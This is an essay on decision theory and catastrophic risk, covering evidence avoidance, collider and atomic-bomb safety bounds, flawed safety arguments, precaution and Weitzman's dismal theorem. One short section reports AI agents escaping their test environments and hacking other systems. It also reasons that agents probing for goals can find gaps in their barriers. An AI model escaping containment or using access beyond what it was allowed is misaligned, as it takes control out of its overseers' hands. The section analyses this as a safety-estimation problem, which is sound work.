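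Suppose that someone choosing between A and B can find out for free whether their ticket is one of the first 11. If it is, they choose B, which is then worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653. Otherwise, both lotteries pay $1,000. Finding out first therefore has the same results as choosing B, which is worth 990 beforehand. Choosing A without looking is worth 1,000, so they should refuse to look. Buchak explains this by the risk of misleading evidence. A person with ticket 1 would learn that it is among the first 11, switch to B, and get nothing instead of $1,000. Under expected utility, the chance that the evidence helps always makes up for this risk, but with r(x) = x² it may not.

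The problem extends beyond Buchak's formula. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* describes a general argument by Peter Wakker from 1988. Suppose an agent would choose one act now but another after learning that some event has occurred, and both acts have the same result if it hasn't. Investigating whether the event has occurred then has the same results as choosing the second act, which the agent now likes less. Wakker and others regard this as a serious drawback of theories that allow it.

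Buchak suggested that refusing evidence may serve a person's practical goals while still being a mistake for someone who wants accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this compromise doesn't work. In their example, someone is 65% confident of a claim, and free evidence is equally likely to move this to 70% or 60%. The evidence has a 45% chance of moving their confidence in the wrong direction. With r(x) = x², this person should expect their beliefs to be less accurate with the evidence than without it, on any measure of accuracy that meets certain conditions, including that people should regard their own current confidence as the best available estimate. Campbell-Moore and Salow leave open whether this makes it reasonable to avoid evidence or unreasonable to avoid risk in this way.

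Ye argues that more informative evidence can't hurt someone who is certain to follow whichever plan looked best beforehand, because it always makes more plans available. The person with the lottery ticket can decide to take A whatever they learn, so looking can't leave them worse off. This restores the first step of Good's proof, in which the decision maker can still choose the act that looked best before the observation. The usual objection is that once the ticket holder learns that their ticket is among the first 11, they prefer B, and it seems irrational to choose A because of a preference they no longer have. Ye doesn't take a side on whether a rational person must stick to such plans.

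The precommitted version of CVaR makes this kind of commitment, so an agent using it has no reason to refuse free evidence. An agent using the nested version may refuse it, even though that version is consistent over time. Suppose a process has a 1% chance of a loss of 100, and α is 10%, so the CVaR is −10. Now add a gauge that shows a warning 10% of the time. After a warning, the chance of the loss is 10%, and without one it is zero. Nobody can act on the warning, but the nested CVaR still falls to −100, because the worst 10% of cases are the warnings, and the worst 10% of cases after a warning are the losses. An agent using the nested version would therefore accept some loss to have the gauge removed.

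An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can refuse evidence that is safe to collect. Designers might add this weight to discourage reckless trials, and end up with an agent that also avoids simulations and warning signals.

### When the probabilities are vague

A similar problem arises for people who can't settle on a single probability. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, describe two urns with ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between the urns. A fair coin decides which urn someone will draw from. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

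Before the toss, the chance of black is exactly 50%, however the marbles are divided, so the bet has an expected value of 1. If the bettor then finds out for free which urn the toss selected, the chance of black could be anything from 0% to 100%, because they know nothing about that urn's contents. The expected value of the bet could then be anything from −1 to 3. True and relevant evidence has turned a precise probability into a completely vague one, an effect called *dilation*.

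If the bettor judges each act by its lowest expected value, they will turn down the bet if they learn which urn it is, and get 0. If they don't learn which urn it is, they will accept the bet and expect 1, so they should be willing to pay any amount below 1 to avoid finding out. Commitment would help here too, since a bettor who was certain to accept the bet whichever urn came up would lose nothing by looking. Judging acts by their lowest expected value is closely related to using CVaR, which is also the lowest expected value over a set of probabilities.

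Bradley and Steele think it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, but they also think a rational person may have vague probabilities. They prefer a more permissive rule, which rules out an act only if another act is better under every probability the person considers possible. After learning which urn it is, the bettor may then accept or refuse the bet, because each choice is better under some of the probabilities. Bradley and Steele prove that this rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes permits doing so. They note that no other rule for vague probabilities does better on this point. This is much weaker than Good's guarantee, since a company with vague beliefs about its new method could follow the rule and still pay to avoid a free simulation.

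## How can anyone know that the probability of disaster is small enough?

The break-even formula, caps and CVaR all require a probability of disaster. For the factory this was 1 in 100,000, and the company hasn't yet had to explain where that number came from. If many other factories had run the same trial, it could estimate the probability from how many had fires. Physicists have faced the harder problem of estimating the probability of disaster for experiments that nobody had run before and that might, in theory, have destroyed the world.

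### Could an atomic bomb set the air on fire?

In 1942, Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists in Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they react, so the heat of the explosion might start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. In an interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division, recalled that he worked on the problem, found such a reaction extremely unlikely, and quickly convinced Teller.

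Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a classified report from 1946. Reacting nuclei heat the air, but the electrons in hot air give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if it produces energy faster than the air loses it, so the report compares the two rates. Where the physicists didn't know a quantity, they chose the most dangerous plausible value. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched.

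Even then, the air lost more energy than it gained at every temperature. At about 100 billion degrees, losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But heating enough air to that temperature would take more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, even if all of its energy went into the air. In a public article, Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air around a real bomb at roughly a million degrees.

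Bethe also pointed to the stars, which contain the same elements at about 20 million degrees and take millions or billions of years to burn them. He admitted that astronomers knew those temperatures only through theory, so he treated the stars as supporting evidence. He added that any improved bomb would need a new calculation.

Konopinski and his co-authors concluded in their 1946 report that no self-sustaining chain of reactions "is likely to be started", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. They conceded that the air might burn in some more complicated way they hadn't considered, and recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

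### Compton's three in a million

Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the project, apparently did put a number on the risk. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him in 1959 and, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, reported that he would let the project go ahead only if the chance of igniting the air and sea was below three in a million. Calculations had supposedly put the chance slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

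In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2000) finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced Compton's figure. The 1946 report contains no probability, and nobody can convert a ratio of 1.6 between losses and gains into a probability without knowing how likely the physicists were to be wrong. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had earlier written that Buck completely misunderstood Compton, but Kent notes that Compton never corrected her.

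The figure is therefore worthless as an estimate, but as a limit it shows the risk Compton may have been willing to accept. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

### What the Moon and the stars can rule out

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many "strange" quarks as well as the ordinary kinds. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract and absorb ordinary nuclei, growing until it had consumed the Earth.

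The laboratory's director commissioned a safety review from four physicists. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, argue that nature has already run similar experiments. The Moon has no atmosphere, so fast nuclei from space, known as cosmic rays, have been hitting the iron in its soil for about 5 billion years. One of their calculations goes as follows:

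1. About 2 × 10²² iron nuclei with energies like RHIC's have struck iron on the Moon.
2. A strangelet created this way would move fast and would probably break up before it came to rest. Assume that this makes the Moon's collisions a million times less dangerous than RHIC's, which leaves the equivalent of 2 × 10¹⁶ collisions.
3. The Moon has survived, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet can't be much more than 1 in 2 × 10¹⁶ per collision.
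4. RHIC would produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the total risk can't be much more than 1 in 100,000.

The answer depends heavily on which of the Moon's collisions resemble those at RHIC. In the table, "gold" stands for all very heavy nuclei.

| Collisions taken as a fair comparison | Number on the Moon so far | Upper bound on the risk from ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron hitting iron, at lower energy | 10²⁸ | 2 in 100 billion |
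| Gold hitting iron, at lower energy | 10²³ | 2 in a million |
| Iron hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | none |

The bound disappears for the collisions most like those in the real experiment. Jaffe and colleagues rely mostly on the first row because they expect strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and consider iron a reasonable substitute for gold.

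Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, worried that the Moon might provide no evidence. A cosmic ray that strikes the Moon hits a nucleus at rest, so whatever it creates flies off at high speed. RHIC's two beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost motionless, with a much better chance of surviving. They therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would stay in the gas between the stars until new stars formed from it, then destroy those stars in explosions like supernovae.

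Let p be the chance that one collision creates a slow strangelet. Dar and colleagues calculate that each star would contain about 10¹⁶ · p strangelets, and that a typical galaxy would lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ · p stars a year. Such a galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae every thousand years. They argue that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had raised that rate by half, so p must be below 10⁻¹⁹. At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the risk from ten years of RHIC is then below 2 in 100 million.

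This argument also has a gap. A strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form. It would decay harmlessly in space, but at RHIC it would have time to hit ordinary matter and start growing. Jaffe and colleagues consider this scenario contrived but accept that it defeats the bound. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, adds other possibilities, such as strangelets that become harmless after absorbing hydrogen, the main gas in space, but keep growing when they absorb the heavier nuclei found on Earth.

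### Why a safe record proves so little

All of these figures are upper bounds. Kent stresses that they are not estimates, because both analyses are consistent with a true risk of zero. But a bound of 1 in 100,000 is also consistent with a true risk of 1 in 100,000, so anyone who relies on the bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were that high.

Dar and colleagues overlooked how annual risk accumulates when they concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their bound on the probability of disaster is 2 in a billion per year, which adds up to 1 over 500 million years. As Kent points out, this bound leaves open a high probability that the collider would destroy the Earth at some point during that time.

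The same limitation applies to any safe record. Suppose n independent trials, each with the same risk p, have all gone well. The probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common standard is to reject any value of p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. For a large n, this leaves:

p < 3/n (roughly, because e⁻³ is about 5%)

After 1,000 safe trials, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the risk per trial is below 3 in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the factory trial's risk is below the break-even probability of 1 in 20,000, the company would need about 60,000 trials without a fire. If the risk were exactly 1 in 20,000, the company would have a 95% chance of burning down the factory before completing those trials.

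The 3/n rule also assumes that every trial carries the same risk, so the furnace records from 100 degrees or below can't be used to limit the estimate of risk at 120. Sometimes far fewer trials are enough. For example, a single safe trial would rule out the gas leak.

The first version of the Brookhaven review described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers removed this after Kent criticised it. In a note added in 2015, Kent guesses how they went wrong. If RHIC were nearly certain to create a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays should have created about 10,000 of them on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would then be practically zero (e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), so its survival seems very reassuring. But if RHIC's risk were 1 in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is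 therefore strong evidence against near-certain disaster but hardly any evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

The revised bounds in the table also correspond to one expected strangelet on the Moon. At the 95% standard, they would all be three times as high.

### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

If the Moon had turned into a strangelet, people might still be here to notice, but other disasters would leave no one to observe them. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that the Earth's long survival is therefore weak evidence that such disasters are rare. Even if these disasters destroyed a typical planet every 10,000 years, anyone able to look back would find that their own planet had been spared.

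*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a supervolcano. Suppose it had a 50% chance of erupting at some time in the past, and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have no eruption and 50 have an eruption with survivors. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited worlds have an eruption in their past, so a geologist who took the record at face value would put the chance at about 9% instead of 50%. If nobody could survive an eruption, no geologist would ever find evidence of one.

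This undermines the strongest-looking bound on RHIC's risk. Some physicists have speculated that empty space is unstable and that a violent enough collision could make it collapse. Jaffe and colleagues cite a calculation that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have already occurred close enough to have affected us, which would put RHIC's risk below 2 in 10³⁶. But a collapse would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see one coming, and anyone alive to count past collapses would count zero, however common they are.

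Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence without this flaw. Astronomers can see that other planets and very old stars have not become strange matter, and most such disasters would have left the Earth unharmed. For a collapse of empty space, they used the Earth's age. If collapses were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such disasters strike a given place less than once in a billion years on average. Assuming that nature triggers them at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, the risk from accelerators is below 1 in 10¹² a year.

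Kent disputes this in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. If disasters strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is just as likely to last 4.6 billion years as one that formed early, so the Earth's date of formation is not evidence of how high that rate is. This objection is right for asteroids and strangelets but seems weaker for a collapse of empty space, which would destroy a region whether or not its planets had formed yet. Tegmark and Bostrom most needed their argument for this case. Kent also objects to the factor of 1,000, which could be as low as 10 on cautious assumptions. The bound would then be 1 in 10¹⁰.

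### Is 2 in 100 million small enough?

For most purposes, a risk of 2 in 100 million is negligible. Kent compares it to a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. But a shark kills one person, and the destruction of the Earth would have killed about 6 billion:

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120

The supernova bound therefore allows an average of up to 120 deaths. The 1 in 100,000 bound from the Moon allows 60,000, a figure that Kent halved in 2015 after finding an error in his earlier versions. Kent argues that RHIC would never have received permission if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He says a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad, because people are normally averse to risk. Alvaro De Rújula, who helped derive the supernova bound, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But anyone who compares risks of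 different sizes has to account for the number of victims somehow, and the company does the same when it multiplies p by L.

Kent then asks what limit would match existing policy. British guidelines for radioactive waste sites set a target risk below 1 in a million a year for accidents that would typically kill about five people. Killing 6 billion people is roughly a billion times worse, so the matching limit is about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. The supernova bound is 2 million times higher. The limit would be stricter still if it also counted people who would otherwise have been born.

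Kent considers several objections, one of which is that the calculation ignores the experiment's benefits. He partly agrees, but replies that benefits can only make a risk worth taking and can't make it negligible, and the public had heard that the risk was negligible. Another objection relies on the "asteroid test", under which any artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent answers that everyone alive will die of something, but that wouldn't excuse an industry that killed an extra 10,000 people a year.

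The step from five deaths to 6 billion is Kent's own, and the officials who wrote the guidelines may not have accepted it. His limit is also far too low for an ordinary safety record to confirm. By the 3/n rule, that would take 3 × 10¹⁵ years without a disaster, about 200,000 times the age of the universe. That much assurance has to come from a vast number of natural trials or from theory.

### When the argument for safety may be wrong

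Jaffe and colleagues reply that theory is enough. RHIC would be dangerous only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) lasted long enough, those lumps were negatively charged, and the collider could make them. They consider each condition unlikely. Strangelets are cold and dense, while the collisions are extremely hot, so making one has been compared to producing an ice cube in a furnace. In one model, which they believe greatly overestimates the danger, the chance that RHIC would make a typical dangerous strangelet is about 2 in 10³⁵. They also argue that a gap in the evidence from the Moon or the stars wouldn't make strangelets any easier to produce.

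If that number is right, it meets even Kent's limit easily. But it assumes that the model is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for including the chance that it isn't. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

A safety report normally gives only the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose this is 1 in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, in which case the disaster would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The chance that the argument is unsound then adds 1 in a million to the probability of disaster, so the total is about 1,000 times the number in the report. Lowering the report's number to 1 in 10³⁵ would hardly change the total.

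The company could make the same mistake. If its engineers calculate a 1 in a billion risk of fire, but there is a 1% chance that they have missed something and a 1% chance of fire if they have, the real risk is about 1 in 10,000. This is twice the break-even probability for a factory worth 1,000,000.

Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where an argument can go wrong:

- **The theory.** Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity was heating it.
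- **The model.** In 1954, the Castle Bravo nuclear test released the energy of 15 million tonnes of TNT instead of the predicted 4 to 8 million. The designers had the right theory but had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
- **The calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

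If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, and the model and the calculation each have a 99% chance, the argument has only about a 98% chance of being sound. Real error rates suggest that these figures aren't too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 or 2 doses in 100 wrong, even though lives depend on them. The supernova argument has about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of at least one error. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the problem of observer selection.

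The hardest number to estimate is P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is unsound. An unsound argument doesn't make the disaster likely, because its conclusion may still be true. If the four conditions for a dangerous strangelet were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance of holding, P(X | not A) would be 1 in 100 million. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the argument, the total probability of disaster would be 1 in 10¹¹, and the expected number of deaths would be 0.06. If P(X | not A) were 1 in 1,000, as in the first example, the expected number of deaths would be about 6,000. Physicists and their critics could therefore agree on every published calculation and still differ by a factor of 100,000 in their estimates of the risk. The lower estimate needs separate justification, since one mistake about strange matter could affect several of the conditions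 at once.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action that nobody can prove safe. Dropping a pencil, for example, has no plausible way of causing a disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own method. Even if the method has only a 10% chance of being right, the 1 in a billion probability from the first example should still rise to about 1 in 10 million.

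The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in a million. A later study of possible black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine near Geneva, used this approach. The first argument was that any black holes would quickly evaporate. The second was that if they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have produced similar ones that stopped inside the Earth and did no harm. The third was that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Kent warns that such arguments are rarely fully independent. For example, the bounds from the Moon and the stars rely on some of the same assumptions about strangelets as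 the theoretical case.

Kent also recommends appointing a separate team to look for flaws, as do Ord and colleagues. The two historical cases differ in this respect. *LA-602 vs RHIC Review*, which summarises an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls the bomb report a genuine discussion of the risk and the RHIC review a work of public relations. That is too harsh on the revised review, which openly describes the assumptions under which its bounds would fail. But Konopinski and his co-authors exaggerated the danger at every step without prompting from critics, while Brookhaven's reviewers withdrew their most reassuring words only after an outsider checked the arithmetic.

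### AI agents that got out of their test environments

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported that December. The harm was recoverable, so the companies could learn from it. But they had relied on the argument that the tests were safe because the agents couldn't reach anything outside, and that argument was wrong.

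Suppose a company calculates that an agent has a 1 in a million chance of escaping if the barriers work as designed, but there is a 1% chance that the barriers have a gap nobody has noticed. A physicist's mistake would not make a strangelet more likely to form, but an agent that tries many ways to complete its task may find the gap and use it, much as the Road Runner program found the corner where its Blocker failed. If the agent would use such a gap half the time, the risk of escape is about 1 in 200, or 5,000 times the company's figure.

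Even thousands of earlier tests without an escape would not show that the risk from a more capable agent is small enough, because that agent may find a gap that the earlier ones missed. After n such tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk of an escape per test is about 3/n, but this limit applies only to the agents that the company tested.

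## Can any gain in information justify a small chance of unrecoverable loss?

Nobody can prove that a dangerous trial has zero risk, so anyone who runs one accepts some chance of an unrecoverable loss. The break-even formula gives an acceptable chance for a loss of any finite size. But some writers argue that certain losses are so bad that no gain could justify even the smallest chance of them.

### Putting a price on the end of the world

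One argument for accepting small risks comes from everyday life. Francis writes in *Summary* that it would be unreasonably timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops. Someone who accepts a 1 in a million risk of death for $5 is acting as if their life were worth $5 million.

That price per life rises for larger risks. At $5 million per life, a person would accept about $830,000 to play one round of Russian roulette, which carries a one in six chance of death. The American judge Richard Posner thinks most people would demand far more, perhaps many billions, according to The Harvard Crimson. But people who demand more for a larger risk are still willing to take it for some amount of money.

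In his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Posner applied this method to the collider at Brookhaven. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, reviews the calculation:

1. The end of humanity would cost 6 billion lives. Posner doubles this to count people who would otherwise have been born, and values each life at $50,000, for a total of $600 trillion.
2. He puts the risk at 1 in 10 million a year, which is an expected loss of $60 million a year. Over ten years, with later losses discounted at 3% a year, this comes to about $500 million.
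3. He puts the collider's benefits at $250 million a year. After its costs, that leaves a gain of about $400 million over the same period.
4. Subtracting the risk leaves −$100 million, so the collider isn't worth running.

Parson objects that small changes in the figures can reverse the answer:

| Figures used | Net value of the collider |
|---|---|
| Posner's own | −$100 million |
| Risk of 1 in 500 million a year | about +$400 million |
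| Benefits of $200 million a year and no risk at all | about 0 |
| A more usual value of life, 40 times as high | about −$20 billion |

The value of $50,000 per life is especially hard to defend. Posner normally values a life at a few million dollars, but divides this by about 100 when the probability of death is below 1 in a million. As a result, an asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people costs $3 quadrillion in his calculations, while a rarer one that kills everybody costs only $600 trillion. Parson finds none of Posner's reasons for the reduction persuasive.

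Parson concludes that Posner's calculations help frame the question but don't answer it. That seems fair for the collider, where the inputs were mostly guesses. Parson's conclusion isn't a reason to think the loss has no finite price, since a company that knew its probabilities and the value of its factory could easily use the same method.

### If the loss is infinite

Taleb and colleagues measure harm by how much it destroys and for how long, so they argue that permanent destruction is an infinite harm. Any nonzero probability of infinite harm gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite gain can outweigh.

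This argument is meant to forbid dangerous trials, but it gives no reason to avoid them, because it counts equally against safer trials and against doing nothing. Suppose one trial has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity and another has a 1 in a billion chance. Both have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation treats them as equally bad. Doing nothing has an infinite expected loss too, because an asteroid large enough to kill most or all people strikes the Earth every 50 to 100 million years.

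Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, reject the idea that all options with infinite payoffs are equally good. Suppose a riskier trial ends in disaster in every case where a safer one would, and in some others. The safer trial is then clearly better, even though both expected losses are infinite.

The natural repair is a *lexical* rule, under which ordinary gains and costs matter only when two options have exactly the same probability of the unrecoverable loss. Dictionary order works the same way, since second letters matter only when the first letters are the same. In practice, someone who follows the rule chooses the option with the lowest total probability of loss.

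Under a lexical rule about extinction, ordinary gains would count only when the options carried exactly the same risk of extinction, which would rarely happen. A cure for cancer would not justify raising that risk by 1 in 10²⁰. Beckstead and Thomas describe a future society that could build a utopia but instead spends nearly everything on searching for a way to achieve an infinite good, because it can never be certain that the search is hopeless. A society that followed the lexical rule would similarly spend nearly everything on ever smaller reductions in risk, and would have little left to make life worth living.

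One could also deny that the loss is infinite. If humanity has a 1 in a million chance each year of dying out from some other cause, it can expect to last about a million years, so a disaster today would destroy a huge but finite future. This reply works only if we are certain that the future is limited. Beckstead and Thomas note that current cosmology doesn't rule out infinite payoffs. If there is even a tiny chance that humanity could last forever, and each extra year adds the same value, the expected loss is infinite again.

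### Is ruin a special kind of harm?

Taleb and colleagues also argue for precaution without using infinite numbers. They would reserve it for harm that is both irreversible and able to spread through a whole system, such as the world's food supply. Anyone proposing an action that risks such harm would have to show with near certainty that it is safe. For local harm, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They allow nuclear power in small amounts because an accident would do mostly local damage, but they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and interbreed with wild plants.

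The risks people take with their own lives every day don't show that anyone may risk the whole species. A pedestrian who steps out at the wrong moment doesn't cause everyone else to do the same, and other people may learn from the mistake. A person may also reasonably risk a life that would have ended anyway, whereas humanity doesn't have to die out.

An obvious objection is that people can suspect almost anything of being ruinous. Taleb and colleagues reply that a suspicion counts only if there is a plausible way for the harm to spread. They add that nature has tried trillions of small variations without destroying life on Earth, so people needn't worry about small acts like scratching their nose. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised defenders of precaution for believing that nature is benign. Taleb and colleagues answer that they trust nature's long record, whether or not nature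 is benign. But that record has the flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom identified, because if a variation had ended in ruin, nobody would be alive to count it.

A more serious problem is that Taleb and colleagues apply their rule regardless of how likely ruin is. Someone who follows it would treat a 1 in 10 chance of global ruin the same as a 1 in 10³⁰ chance, as long as both harms could spread.

Refusing to act can also do great harm. Defenders of genetically modified crops argue that they could prevent hunger, and that "golden rice" could provide vitamin A to people who lack it. Taleb and colleagues compare this argument to urging people to play "Russian roulette in order to get out of poverty". They point out that there are safer remedies, such as adding vitamins to ordinary food. That reply works when a safer remedy exists and the harm from going without is local, but it fails if refusing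 to act could itself lead to ruin. Taleb and colleagues advise people facing such a threat to stop whatever is causing it instead of adding a new intervention, but this advice doesn't help with threats that people don't cause, such as asteroids.

### The dismal theorem

Even if no single outcome is infinitely bad, the expected loss may still have no limit. The economist Martin Weitzman reached this conclusion about climate change, in a result he called the "dismal theorem". The argument in Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, runs roughly as follows:

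1. Let C be future consumption as a share of today's, after subtracting the damage from climate change. The poorer people are, the more an extra unit of consumption is worth to them. Suppose it is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2 and consumption falls to a tenth, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much as it is today.
2. Apart from a discount for time, people today should be willing to give up E[C^(−η)] to provide one certain extra unit in the future.
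3. If the logarithm of C follows a bell curve and its spread is known, this amount is finite. Extreme falls in consumption become unlikely faster than the value of an extra unit rises.
4. In reality, people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, n. Allowing for the possibility that the true spread is larger than it looks gives a distribution with *fat tails*, in which extreme outcomes are still rare but much less so than under a bell curve.
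5. The probability of an extreme fall now shrinks only as a power of its size on the logarithmic scale, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. The growth always wins, so E[C^(−η)] is infinite.

More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin enough. If Weitzman is right, observations alone cannot determine how much people should pay to avoid such a catastrophe.

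Weitzman then removes the infinity by assuming consumption can't fall below some minimum. He derives the minimum from λ, which measures how much consumption a society would give up to reduce the risk of its own end. If η is 2 and λ is 100, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption, and if λ is 1,000, it is about 0.1%. The expected value is now finite, but it depends heavily on the chosen minimum. It grows without limit as λ grows, and nobody knows the right value of λ.

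Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he explains why with a simpler model, which the table below illustrates with round numbers. Each tenfold fall in consumption does 100 times as much harm as the one before. The expected harm depends on how quickly the probability of such falls shrinks as they get larger.

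| Consumption falls to | Harm | Probability, shrinking 1,000-fold | Expected harm | Probability, shrinking 10-fold | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in a million | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

The expected harm adds up to about 0.11, however many rows one adds, if the probability shrinks 1,000-fold at each step, but it keeps growing without limit as rows are added if the probability shrinks only 10-fold. Both distributions have fat tails in Nordhaus' sense, so fat tails alone aren't enough for the dismal theorem to hold.

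In Weitzman's model, the fat tail applies to the logarithm of consumption, which makes the extremes much more likely. For example, the chance that consumption falls tenfold more than j times might shrink in proportion to 1/j¹⁰. Going from 10 such falls to 11 would then reduce the probability by only about 60%, while the harm would still grow 100-fold. Nordhaus sees little reason to think this distribution is the right one.

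Nordhaus also criticizes the assumption that harm has no limit as consumption approaches zero. Suppose an asteroid has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of wiping out all consumption, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's original assumption, people should pay, even if the chance were only 1 in 10 to the power of a million. In practice, societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

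To estimate how fat the tail is, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in about 1% of cases. Even so, the largest falls were rare enough that η would have to be about 4 for the theorem to apply. Nordhaus considers that higher than people's normal aversion to risk, and Weitzman considers 2 plausible.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a country in crisis can trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them, but nobody could help if the whole world were in crisis. The data also can't include a disaster that ended civilisation. Nordhaus separately cites ice cores covering 400,000 years, which suggest that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by at most about 12°C. Weitzman had already answered that a limit on temperature wouldn't limit the harm, because nobody knows how much damage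 such temperatures would do.

Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions, but Weitzman is also right that a finite answer may depend almost entirely on a guess about the worst case. Weitzman is far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities (Weitzman 2011). He also accepts that the problem disappears if people know in advance that the damage is limited. A fire that can destroy only one factory meets this condition, but a disaster that could spread across the world may not.

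### Ignoring very small probabilities

Perhaps people should treat very small probabilities as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a 1714 letter. The Harvard physicist Gary Feldman took a similar view of the Brookhaven collider, telling The Harvard Crimson that the risk was so close to zero that weighing it against the benefits wouldn't help.

But anyone can make a probability smaller by describing the outcome in more detail. Suppose the company ignores every outcome with a probability below 1 in 100,000. It would then count a 1 in 10,000 risk of fire. But if the fire is equally likely to start in any of 20 machines, the risk for each machine is 1 in 200,000, and a company that lists the fires by machine will ignore all of them.

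Repeating a trial causes the same problem. The company ignores a 1 in 200,000 risk of fire from a single trial. If it runs 1,000 such trials and considers each separately, it ignores a total risk of about 0.5%.

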